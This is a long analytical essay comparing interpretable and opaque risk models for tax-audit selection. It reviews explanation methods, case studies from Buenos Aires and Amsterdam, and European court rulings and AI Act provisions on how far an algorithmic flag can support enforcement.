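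Because few returns contain errors, a tax authority would have to adapt the formula to count a missed error as worse than a needless audit. Otherwise the search will favour an empty list, which never flags anyone. In the invented example of 100,000 returns, the useful model flags 600 correct returns and misses 4,600 wrong ones. It therefore misclassifies 5,200 returns, while an empty list misclassifies only 5,000.

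A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Older methods choose the questions one at a time, taking whichever looks best at that point. Rudin warns that such methods may produce 200 conditions when five would be enough. Newer methods search for the best small tree as a whole.

An explainable boosting machine can handle many more facts. It learns a separate curve for each fact, showing how the score changes as that fact changes, and a table for some pairs of facts. Then it adds everything up:

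score = baseline + f₁(personnel costs) + f₂(address) + f₁₂(personnel costs, address) + …

For the joinery in the earlier example, this would be 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70. SHAP divided the combination's 0.30 between the two facts, whereas this model has a separate term for it. Real models of this type add the terms in log-odds, then convert the total into a probability. Fidelity is perfect because the list of terms is the calculation. Comprehensibility is less certain, since a model with 40 curves and many pair tables takes much longer to understand than three rules.

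### Testing explanations against a known answer

Researchers can see how an explainable boosting machine reaches its predictions, so they can use it to check explanation programs. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained one on a US health survey of about 442,000 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then ran two explanation programs, SHAP and LIME, on the model as if it were opaque.

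One test compared SHAP's and LIME's rankings of the facts by importance with the model's own, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 sample explanations and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 however many it had. About six of LIME's ten most important facts were among the true ten.

These rankings cover the whole population, so they do not show how often an explanation of a single case would mislead an auditor. But the programs made these mistakes on a model that people can read, and they seem unlikely to do better on an unreadable one.

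Users of an opaque model have no correct explanation to check against, so they can see only that different explanations conflict. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person, based on 12 facts from census data. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first fact, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth as most important.

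Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Other differences come from settings unrelated to the taxpayer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as established that SHAP's results depend on how the data represent a fact, for example as a firm's exact age or as an age band, and that LIME's depend on its own random sampling. SHAP also needs a reference group, and Bordt and colleagues built a small example in which changing that group moved almost all the credit from one fact to another. An auditor might therefore see one explanation for the joinery if the program compared it with all firms, and a different one if it compared it only with other joineries.

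Bordt and colleagues also trained a model on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same type of model on random labels, so that it could learn nothing about cancer. The two models' SHAP charts were hard to tell apart, so an auditor who finds a chart plausible has learned very little about whether the model works.

### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues think such explanations can be useful when everyone involved wants the same thing. An auditor and a data scientist at the same authority both want to find the missing tax, so neither gains from a misleading chart. But once the joinery's owner appeals, the authority has an incentive to give him the explanation that is hardest to dispute.

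The authority would have many explanations to choose from. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. The authority can also choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself.

A developer can also deceive the explanation program deliberately. Many of the altered copies that SHAP and LIME feed a model look unlike any real return. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a biased classifier can use this difference to hide its bias. For example, a dishonest developer could write a model that flags owners born abroad when it receives a real return, but applies an innocent rule about turnover when it receives an artificial copy. The explanation program would mostly test the innocent rule and report that turnover drove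 the score. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence.

A tax authority that builds its own models has little reason to do this, but a company that sells models to authorities has more, especially if the contract requires a clean fairness report.

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its outputs for different groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it doesn't help the joinery's owner, who wants to know about his own firm and probably has no access to the model.

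They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. Interpretable models remove the choice between competing explanations but not the choice between competing models. Rudin's own account of why simple models can predict well suggests that there may be many models to choose from.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

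Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. She makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful entries, which describes most of a tax return. She explains that, with a finite set of past cases, many different models usually predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes some simple models, but finding one is difficult.

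But if many models are about equally accurate, they may flag different firms. The joinery might rank first under one readable rule list and go unflagged under another. The authority could truthfully show the owner the rule that flagged his firm, but it could not claim that the data required that rule. It could also pick the list that looks best in public. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose a model that makes sense to them. That seems right, as long as the authority records why it chose its model.

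Rudin's best-known example is a CORELS list with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts. With that many entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error if clerks mistype 1% of the entries. However, the comparison provides little evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

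Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant to a tax office. The algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when her team read the models, noticed faults in the data, corrected them and retrained the models. Auditors could likewise check the data for faults when a curve in a model makes no sense to them.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues give an example of such a fault. Their models seemed to do very well at first, but two of their inputs, an angina or heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, often follow from the heart attack that the models were supposed to detect. Removing these inputs lowered every model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by about 0.05. The best and worst of ten models were then only 0.0045 apart, with the explainable boosting machine at 0.8430 and the best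 opaque model at 0.8440. A tax model could have the same fault if it used a field that staff fill in only after an audit has begun.

In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, had the highest average AUC over 40 datasets (0.9188), just ahead of two opaque boosted-tree models (0.9174 and 0.9168). The paper's own, more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below these three. Requiring a model to be compact may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, even where interpretability itself does not.

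Simple models can do much worse than complex ones on some data. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on a scale that balances missed cases against false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782, close to the 0.815 of boosted trees. On another, it scored 0.358 and boosted trees 0.974, although a decision tree reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes/no predictions such as fraud. An authority therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own data, because results from other data can't show which one will suit it.

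The most serious recent challenge to Rudin's claim comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies past cases with their outcomes, and the network predicts the new ones without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces rankings from October 2026 in which such models hold the top places and linear models are close to the bottom. On 98 classification datasets, the leader was on average 9.7% behind the best method for each dataset, and the best linear model was 31.0% behind. But random forests, which are also opaque, did only slightly better than the linear model, at 27.6%. The ranking shows that the best opaque models have improved a great deal, but its 41 methods did not include an explainable boosting machine, so it does not show how far ahead the best opaque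 models are of the best interpretable one.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues made that comparison with two somewhat older foundation models, and neither had a meaningful lead on their health data. The stronger one took about 19 minutes to score 88,000 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second. That difference matters to an office that scores millions of returns.

Rystrøm and colleagues regard some trade-off as inevitable, because limiting a model's complexity limits what it can represent. They add that a simple model may perform acceptably on average by fitting the majority well and small groups poorly. A tax model might be accurate for ordinary joineries but not for the few firms that build church organs. In the heart attack data, though, the opaque boosted trees had the same problem as the explainable boosting machine. At the same threshold, each found a share of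 heart attacks about 13 percentage points lower among women than among men.

The researchers reduced the interpretable model's gap to about one point by editing its curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Deleting the terms for sex still left a gap of about four points, because other facts carried some of the same information. Standard methods corrected the opaque model equally well, so interpretability did not make the result fairer. However, editing the interpretable model left a record of exactly what the researchers had changed, which an inspector could check.

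Suppose that, in the invented audit example, an interpretable model is slightly less accurate than the opaque one, so that 380 of the 1,000 returns it flags contain errors, rather than 400. If officials can read the model's reasons and have the power to drop flags, they might drop 200, as in the earlier calculation, 10 of them wrongly. Auditors would then find 370 errors in 800 audits, a hit rate of 46%, compared with 40% for the opaque model.

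### The Buenos Aires fraud detector

Evidence from tax data is scarce because authorities rarely release the data. The fullest comparison is in *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* (2024), for which Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues built a prototype with the Buenos Aires tax authority to detect fraud in the city's tax on gross turnover. A case counted as fraud if the net assessed amount differed from the declared tax base by more than 10% over a quarter.

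The authority supplied 6,465 real cases with nine facts about each, such as whether labour costs fitted net sales and whether the firm had under-reported working hours. Two of the facts were the same in every case, so they were useless. About half the cases had at least one missing entry, which the researchers coded as "unknown". Most of the cases were duplicates, or matched another case on every fact but had a different outcome, and no model can tell an honest firm from a fraudulent one when their data are identical.

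The researchers then generated 1,300 synthetic cases meant to resemble the real ones, and trained nine models. Fraudulent cases made up 23% (301) of the synthetic data, but apparently less than 10% of the real data. The results therefore do not show how well the models would work on the city's taxpayers.

The table gives the accuracy that Górski and colleagues reported. The other two columns come from their counts of right and wrong answers in 195 test cases, 45 of which were fraudulent.

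| Model | Accuracy | Cases flagged | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.66 | 69 | 24 (35%) |
| Boosted trees | 0.66 | 81 | 30 (37%) |
| Tree derived from the neural network | 0.65 | 71 | 24 (34%) |
| Random forest | 0.64 | 73 | 27 (37%) |
| Support vector classifier | 0.63 | 83 | 28 (34%) |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 98 | 33 (34%) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 41 | 14 (34%) |
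| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 104 | 34 (33%) |
| Bayesian rule list | 0.31 | 175 | 43 (25%) |

A program that always predicted "no fraud" would have been right in 150 of the 195 cases (77%), more than any of the nine models, but it would have found no fraud. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for choosing audits. The share of frauds among the flagged cases is more useful, and picking cases at random would give a share of 23%.

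The opaque models have almost no advantage in the share of flagged cases that were fraud. That share was 35% for the neural network, compared with 34% for the ordinary decision tree and 33% for the logistic regression, both of which people can read. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper also has small inconsistencies. The 195 test cases are 15% of the synthetic data, not the stated 20%, and the counts for nearest neighbours imply an accuracy of 70%, not 60%.

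The tree derived from the neural network is close to what Rudin has in mind. The researchers trained it to imitate the network and lost one percentage point of accuracy. An authority could then discard the network and use the tree, so the rules auditors read would be the ones that produced the prediction. Górski and colleagues similarly argue that there may be little reason to use an opaque model if an interpretable one does about as well. But the full tree was so large that the researchers printed only one small branch, and they found even that hard to follow.

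The rule list flagged 175 of the 195 cases, and its hit rate of 25% was barely better than chance. Two of the researchers, both with a legal background, still preferred it. They graded each method on how easily a taxpayer could understand it and how much it would help the taxpayer contest the result, but not on fidelity. They gave the rule list full marks on both counts. They rated LIME the best of the post hoc methods, but thought it was not quite clear enough for direct use in tax decisions.

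The list is easy to read, and a careful reader will notice that something is wrong with it. A firm whose labour costs and purchases don't fit its sales, and which has also under-reported working hours, gets a 22.4% probability of fraud, about the average for the data. A firm that files its payroll forms and has none of the listed problems reaches the last line, which gives it a probability of 98.1%. Two of the eight rules, as printed, can never apply because they repeat the conditions of earlier rules. The paper restates the 98.1% in plain words without commenting on it.

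This supports Rudin in one respect, because anyone can find these faults in a few minutes, which nobody could do with the neural network. It also shows that people can give a model the highest rating for clarity without asking whether its rules make sense.

The account of the derived tree has a different problem, as it does not match the facts of the case it describes. Górski and colleagues used one fraudulent case to illustrate every method, and described how it passed through the tree. According to their description, the firm had not declared an incorrect proportional share of its income, but in the table of facts for the case, it had. They end by classifying the case as fraud because the entry comparing labour costs and purchases with sales was missing, but the table includes that entry, with the value "false". Perhaps they described another case by mistake, or misread the diagram.

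Whatever the cause, using an interpretable model did not prevent a wrong explanation, because people still had to put the decision tree's path into words. A taxpayer who received these sentences in a letter could at least disprove them with her own file, whereas she could not check a SHAP value. But an authority would do better to have software write out the path directly from the tree.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

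Amsterdam tried an interpretable model called Smart Check on real welfare applicants. It scored their applications and flagged those that officials should investigate for mistakes or fraud. The model was an explainable boosting machine that used 15 facts about each applicant. The city left out nationality, sex and age.

The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and the bias shrank in tests. When the city ran a pilot on new applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the officials at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

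Amsterdam dropped its model because, although interpretable, it did not work well enough. The developers found the bias by counting incorrect flags in each group, which they could also have done with an opaque model.

### Courts on self-learning systems

Two European courts have gone some way towards Rudin's position. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control and approval. The body must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case.

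In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the use of air passengers' data in a case brought by the Belgian Ligue des droits humains. EU law allows authorities to compare passengers' booking data with "pre-determined criteria" when looking for terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to find out why a program had picked someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

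Both rulings ban systems that change themselves, whether or not those systems are opaque. Taken literally, the bans would cover an explainable boosting machine that retrains itself every night, even though anyone can read the latest version, but not an opaque neural network that staff train once and then freeze. The courts' reasons also apply to the frozen network, because it too can leave an authority unable to explain a result.

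Neither ruling requires interpretable models for choosing tax audits. The French ruling concerns decisions based only on an algorithm, and the EU ruling interprets a law on passenger data. Górski and colleagues likewise see no general duty to use interpretable models where the system merely helps officials decide which cases to examine.

### Whether officials can use an interpretable model

A model that a statistician can read may still mean little to an auditor. The lawyers among Górski and colleagues found the workings of the interpretable models hard to understand, as well as the post hoc explanations, until their technical colleagues described both in ordinary language. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Bell and others for the finding that interpretable models are not always easier for the people who use them to understand. Logistic regression got poor marks from the two lawyers because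 a taxpayer would not know what to make of a weight of 0.63. (It means that the odds of fraud are 88% higher if labour costs don't fit net sales.)

But officials do not have to understand the whole model. Rudin points out that they often have to combine the score with things they know that are not in the database. Suppose the joinery's auditor finds an invoice for a machine that explains the low personnel costs. In the additive model, the auditor can remove the 0.20 for personnel costs and the 0.30 for the combination. This leaves 0.20, well below the limit of 0.50, so the flag is no longer justified. This takes some training but no knowledge of statistics.

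Interpretable models also have practical drawbacks. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for very compact models take much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise to build, and that many organisations lack people who can do it. Building them has become easier since she wrote. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes InterpretML, a free software package that trains explainable boosting machines and shows their curves.

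A short rule list is also easier to leak than a neural network, since a departing employee could memorise it. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, because a good score should improve only when the thing it measures improves. This is not very convincing when an evader can lower their risk score just by changing their address.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule, that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The milder rule suits tax authorities better because it doesn't assume how the models will compare. Austria's centre, for example, could train an explainable boosting machine on the same past audits as its present classifiers, use each to select some of next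 year's cases, and compare the tax that auditors recover. If the opaque model's selections brought in far more, the ministry would have a reason to keep using it to choose audits. If the difference were a few cases in a thousand, it would be hard to justify leaving auditors without explanations for its predictions.

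## Which enforcement steps a flag can support in law

A reason that an auditor can understand may still be too weak for a judge. In 2017 Spain's tax agency suspected Taberna La Montillana, a restaurant business in Córdoba, of hiding sales, because the business declared a profit margin well below the average for its trade. On that basis, a local court gave the agency permission to enter the premises without warning. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Sentencia 1231/2020, de 1 de octubre de 2020*.

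The four views differ on when an authority owes someone reasons, and on whether those reasons must include why the model flagged them. Legal requirements depend on the enforcement step. Authorities have broad freedom to choose whom to audit, but much less to search a building, block an account, demand money or punish someone.

### Entering the premises

The Spanish judges distrusted the average itself because they could not tell which reports it came from, which businesses the agency had counted as the same trade, or whether it allowed for the size of the premises, the number of staff and the location. The comparison seemed to be national, and a tavern in Córdoba may earn less than one in Madrid without hiding any income.

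A better explanation of the flag could have answered some of these questions. But the judges also held that below-average profits alone do not establish fraud, much less justify entering a building, so a flag based only on such profits would fail even if fully explained.

In July 2017 two agency officials had visited one of the company's establishments and asked for till records, sales figures and bank certificates within ten days. The company sent in documents a week later. The agency also left this out of its request, so the judge who authorised the search did not know about it, although it cast doubt on the claim that only a surprise visit would secure the evidence. An explanation program would not have revealed it either, because it explains only the score, not whether a letter would have worked instead of a search.

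The 2020 ruling requires a judge to test the agency's information before accepting it. Under the test described in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1163/2021, de 23 de septiembre de 2021* (2021), entry must be useful to the inspection, no milder measure may be available, and the judge must weigh the benefits against the intrusion. Comparisons with other firms can still count in exceptional cases, if the judge has checked where they come from and if other circumstances, such as how the taxpayer responded to earlier requests, make entry strictly necessary.

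The 2020 ruling also required the agency to open an inspection and notify the taxpayer before it asked for permission to enter. Spain's parliament removed that requirement in 2021, so a judge can now authorise entry before an inspection formally begins. The rule about averages still applied, and Catalonia's high court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Cataluña, repeated it in *Sentencia 3683/2022, de 28 de octubre de 2022* (2022).

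In February 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Italgomme Pneumatici and Others v. Italy* that Italy's rules on tax inspections of business premises violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the rules gave officials too much discretion over when to enter and what to examine, with too little control by judges. An official who can enter without giving a reason can also enter because of an unexplained risk score, though the case was not about algorithms.

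### Blocking a bank account

Poland's tax code lets the head of the revenue administration have a bank block a firm's account for up to 72 hours. The available information, in particular the results of a risk analysis, must indicate that the firm may be using banks for tax fraud and that the block is necessary to prevent it. Extending the block by up to three months requires a justified fear that the firm will not pay tax worth more than €10,000.

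A score can support the 72-hour block almost on its own, because the legal test depends only on what the analysis indicates. Extending the block depends on whether the firm is likely to pay, so an official needs facts such as its debts, assets and any recent transfers abroad.

There is a good argument for allowing the short block, because a company set up for VAT fraud can empty its account in an afternoon, long before an auditor has read its invoices. But three days without an account could make the joinery pay its wages late, and three months could close it. Like a frozen tax refund, the block costs the company money before anyone has found an error, so the official who orders it should at least know whether the score came from a chain of suspicious transfers or from an unusual wage bill.

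### A tax bill with only a flag behind it

The fullest comparison of tax demands comes from a project on automated administrative decisions, led by the public law professor Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in which experts apply their own law to the same invented cases. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program*, and twelve other experts consider a case in which a Mrs Lupin receives a demand for more tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. The demand comes from a data-mining algorithm called the Income Variations Targeting System, although her income was the same as in 2021. The authority cannot explain the demand.

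The answers are expert opinions about a hypothetical case. No court has decided it.

| Legal system | What the experts expect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The fiscal court examines her finances and sets the correct tax | A flag is not sufficient justification |
| Netherlands | The court probably annuls the demand | No reasons |
| United Kingdom | The court probably quashes the demand | No "proper, adequate and intelligible" reasons |
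| France | The court quashes the demand | The authority has not proved its claim |
| Italy | The court can annul it, and she can have an official review it | No reasons |
| Spain | The demand may be void | No reasons |
| China | The court probably quashes the demand | No factual basis and no human check |
| Estonia | The authority has to review the demand | It must ensure that its decisions are accurate |
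| Austria | The Federal Finance Court decides the case afresh | The court may not adopt the algorithm's result unexamined |
| United States | An official hears her appeal within the tax agency | The official must explain the demand or drop it |
| European Union | The court quashes the demand | No human involvement, or no reasons |

The EU cannot levy taxes, so its row describes a similar decision by one of its financial supervisors.

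The experts' answer for the United States is the least favourable to the taxpayer, because they think a court is unlikely to examine her tax afresh. That seems too pessimistic, because the US Tax Court normally decides disputed tax bills afresh, on the evidence the two sides present. The experts also cite a New York county that used an algorithm to reassess property. Homes that had fallen in value did not get lower tax bills, and a state court let most of the owners' claims go ahead.

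The experts' broad agreement is less impressive because the case is easy: the authority has nothing except the flag. The British expert calls the question relatively uncomplicated. Auditors more often start with a flag and then find something, as at the joinery. The experts did not have to decide what happens to the flag then, though several of their answers indicate how they would deal with it.

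Zußner, who answered for Austria, thinks Mrs Lupin could not force the authority to explain the algorithm. The Federal Finance Court would establish the facts itself and give its own reasons for its decision. The German experts expect their fiscal court to do much the same, and they add that she could not sue for an explanation without also challenging the tax bill. If either court found undeclared rent in her bank statements, she would owe tax on it even if the algorithm remained unexplained.

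The French answer separates the two questions even more clearly. Mrs Lupin would not get the source code, because French law protects information used to investigate offences, but she would still win. The authority has to show that its correction is valid, and it must give her the documents it is using against her. It should also have sent her a proposed correction and let her comment.

In India, a similar exchange happens earlier. Under a 2021 reform, information about a taxpayer from the tax board's risk management strategy can count as a sign that income has escaped tax. The taxpayer normally receives this information and can respond before an official reopens the year. A bare score such as 870 would make the exchange pointless, because the taxpayer needs a specific claim to respond to, such as a buyer's report of paying them €30,000 that is not in their return.

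De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, distinguishes countries where the demand fails for lack of reasons from those where it fails for lack of evidence. The difference matters on appeal because a Dutch court can let the authority repair faulty reasoning while the case is pending. An official can then add evidence that he already had but left out of the letter, but this does not help if he had none.

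Some writers don't treat the model as separate from the tax decision. In the EU answer, Parona expects an authority that lost in court to explain how its system works, as far as possible, before it imposes a new penalty. Di Pietro (2026), in *GTP4 Chat y su aplicación en el sistema fiscal nacional*, argues that tax agencies should discuss algorithmic results with taxpayers and mention them in their decisions, or courts may annul those decisions. This advice is sensible when the result is part of the agency's case. At the joinery, however, the evidence is the four unrecorded workers, so mentioning the score would only give the owner's lawyer something irrelevant to attack.

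### When the model's figure goes into the bill

When a model's output is part of a decision, the authority must be able to defend the model. Dutch municipalities use models to estimate home values, which help determine owners' taxes. On 17 August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court considered what an owner who disputes a value is entitled to know. In the main passage, quoted in De Bont's *Het procesdossier* (2020), the court said that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it open to inspection and checking. Otherwise the owner faces a "black box" and cannot argue with the authority on equal terms.

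A homeowner can use such information to check the valuation. If the model assumed a floor area of 140 square metres and the house has 115, the value is probably too high. A municipality would find it hard to comply with the ruling using a model whose assumptions nobody can state, although the ruling does not require a simple model. Meeting the standard took work even for ordinary property models. Five years after the ruling, Kastelein (2023), in *Van black box naar glass box*, was still studying how to make the values more understandable.

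Italy reached a similar position through disputes over software that assigned teachers to posts (Galetta and Pinotti 2023). Italian legislation doesn't define an automated administrative decision, so the courts had to develop many of the rules (Galetta and D'Ancona 2026, *Italy*). In rulings 2270 and 8472 to 8474 of 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion. But the authority must still give reasons, and a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. According to De Bellis, someone who goes to court can also ask about the accuracy of the data and the criteria the programmers used. She notes that none of these cases concerned tax fraud, where the case for secrecy is stronger.

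In both countries the software supplied the content of the decision, a property value or a teaching post. A risk score does not normally affect the amount of a tax bill, but it can indirectly. Austrian and German law let the authority estimate the tax when a firm's books are missing or unreliable, and an official may then use the same comparison that produced the flag to make the estimate.

Suppose the joinery has a turnover of €800,000 and declares personnel costs of 26%, or €208,000. If similar firms spend 40% on average, its expected costs are €320,000, and €112,000 in wages may be unrecorded. If the authority compares the joinery only with firms that own the same kind of machinery, the average might be 32%, or €256,000, which reduces the gap to €48,000. The choice of comparison group more than doubles the estimate, so the owner needs to know how the authority made it. He had little use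 for that information when the comparison was used only to select him for an audit.

Dutch procedure may give a taxpayer access to more than the data behind the bill. The authority must send the court every document available to it that could matter to the dispute, including documents it did not use. A court cannot refuse a request for a document just because other evidence would be enough to decide against the taxpayer. The owner could therefore argue that the reasons for his flag belong in the file, for instance if the new machine is one of them. If the reasons are unrelated to any disputed point, the authority has a good argument for leaving them out. It can also ask the court to keep some material secret. De Bont complains that these rules already fill files with documents that help neither side.

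### When the citizen has to supply the proof

In Mrs Lupin's case, most of the experts expect the authority to have to justify its demand. Sometimes the burden of proof falls on the other party. If the French tax authority sets a taxpayer's tax on its own initiative, the taxpayer must prove that the amount is wrong. Authorities also often require benefit claimants to prove that they are entitled to the money.

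De Bellis also compares how courts would decide a hypothetical case. An algorithm flags a man who receives unemployment benefit, and most of the people it flags are foreigners. He gets a letter ordering him to prove he is out of work or repay the money plus a penalty. If he had no proof, a German court would uphold the demand for repayment without considering whether the algorithm discriminated. He would also face serious difficulty without proof in an American court or the EU's Court of Justice.

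As in the American tax credit audits, the missing proof is the legal ground for taking the money, but the person had to supply proof only because he was flagged. The duty to give reasons hardly helps him, since "you sent no proof" is an accurate and complete reason.

Statistics might help him more. According to De Bellis, Austrian and Dutch authorities could have to disclose how many foreigners the system had flagged, although both could probably keep the code secret. In China, the government would bear the burden of ruling out bias and would need to disclose the system's parameters to do so.

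American courts have been more willing to require disclosure of how software sets payments. Idaho refused to reveal how a program calculated support for adults with developmental disabilities, calling it a trade secret. A federal court held that the refusal violated the recipients' right to due process. De Bellis thinks a court would be less likely to find a violation when a system only flags people, who can then send in documents.

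### A correct bill after an unlawful selection

A taxpayer who owes the full amount assessed may still win the case because of how the tax authority obtained its evidence. The Dutch tax authority used number-plate cameras to check whether employees drove company cars privately. In February 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court excluded that evidence in a dispute over wage tax, a ruling that Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2018) discuss. The law did not give the authority a sufficiently precise power to collect such photographs on that scale, even though the photographs themselves were easy to understand.

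In a December 2021 ruling on risk selection, the same court held that a flaw in how the authority chose a return for checking does not normally cancel the tax that the check uncovers. The result can differ if the selection criterion violated a fundamental right, for example by discriminating on grounds of origin or religion.

In tax cases, this exception is the strongest legal support for the view that officials must know the grounds for a flag. If a model flagged the joinery's owner because he was born abroad, the authority might have to give up the tax on the four workers. The owner can object only if he, his lawyer or a court can find out what the model used. Unless the authority knows this too, it cannot rule out that the model used his birthplace.

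### Penalties and criminal charges

A penalty requires evidence of why someone underpaid, as well as how much. The joinery's owner may owe wage tax on four workers because he hid them, or because his accountant misread the rules on family members who help out. He could owe the same tax either way, but the penalty should differ. A score calculated from wages and addresses doesn't show which explanation is true.

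The experts set stricter conditions for penalties. In France the authority always has to prove its case for a penalty, even where the taxpayer would have to disprove the tax itself. The British expert thinks fairness plainly requires the authority to give reasons, since it wants to punish Mrs Lupin. Wang compares her case with Chinese rules on traffic cameras. Under a law revised in 2021, officials can use electronic recordings to impose a penalty only after they have reviewed them and experts have checked the equipment. He argues that a tax authority would likewise need a person to verify the system's evidence. A risk score is weaker evidence than a camera's recording of an offence, because it shows only that a taxpayer resembles others who broke the rules.

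In Germany, careless underpayment can lead to a fine, and deliberate fraud goes to a criminal court. In both cases the authority has to prove its accusation beyond reasonable doubt. The German experts write that the algorithm's flag has "no evidentiary value" for this, because criminal procedure does not admit algorithmic or statistical assessments. This explanation is too broad, since German courts do hear expert testimony on DNA matches, which rest on statistics. But that testimony concerns a trace from the case itself, and the flag offers nothing comparable.

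A flag can still help investigators decide where to look, within limits. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble states that the ban does not cover tools that assess the likelihood of financial fraud by companies from suspicious transactions. A tax authority could therefore use a model that follows invoices between firms, but not one that uses only an owner's character and background to predict whether he will commit a crime.

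### The AI Act's right to an explanation

If an authority bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets that person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Parona thinks she could not use it, because the annex excludes systems that detect financial fraud. He places the exclusion in point 5(d), which deals with emergency calls, but it is in point 5(b), as De Bellis says. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud.

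How far the fraud exception reaches depends on where it appears in the law. The law firm William Fry notes that the rules on life and health insurance contain no such exception, so an insurer's pricing system remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. The firm was commenting on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), treats the exception's reach as one of the questions for banks and other financial companies.

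A model that selects tax returns does not assess anyone's credit, so the exception is irrelevant. The model is not on the list because no entry covers ordinary tax administration. The nearest entry is law enforcement, but under recital 59 of the Act, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law-enforcement systems. A model could fall under that entry if the authority used it to profile suspects in a criminal investigation. Parona's conclusion about Mrs Lupin is therefore probably correct, but for a different reason from the one he gives.

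Benefit claimants have a better case. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The fraud exception belongs to the entry on credit, so it probably does not remove a benefit fraud detector from the list, though De Bellis thinks it would. An authority could instead argue that its system only prepares work for officials, since the Act exempts some preparatory tasks. But that exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a model like the Dutch childcare one could well be high-risk.

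Neither Mrs Lupin nor a parent can expect much from Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which have been postponed. A parent who relied on it before then would probably face the objection that no system counts as high-risk yet.

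The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The restriction does not apply if an official makes the decision and does more than approve the output. The Dutch data protection regulator has set five conditions for automated risk selection. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government describes them as criteria for situations that the restriction does not cover. Under Dutch guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if the official understands how the selection works and how it affects the final decision. An official who sees only a score of 870 would struggle to meet that standard if the score had much influence on the outcome.

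### What each step requires

According to Staudinger and colleagues, tax authorities cannot claim back taxes without a comprehensible prediction. The table compares that claim with the rules and opinions for each step. The standards come from different countries, so no single authority is subject to all of them.

| Step | Standard | What the flag can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Audit selection | A lawful purpose and lawful criteria | It can be the whole reason |
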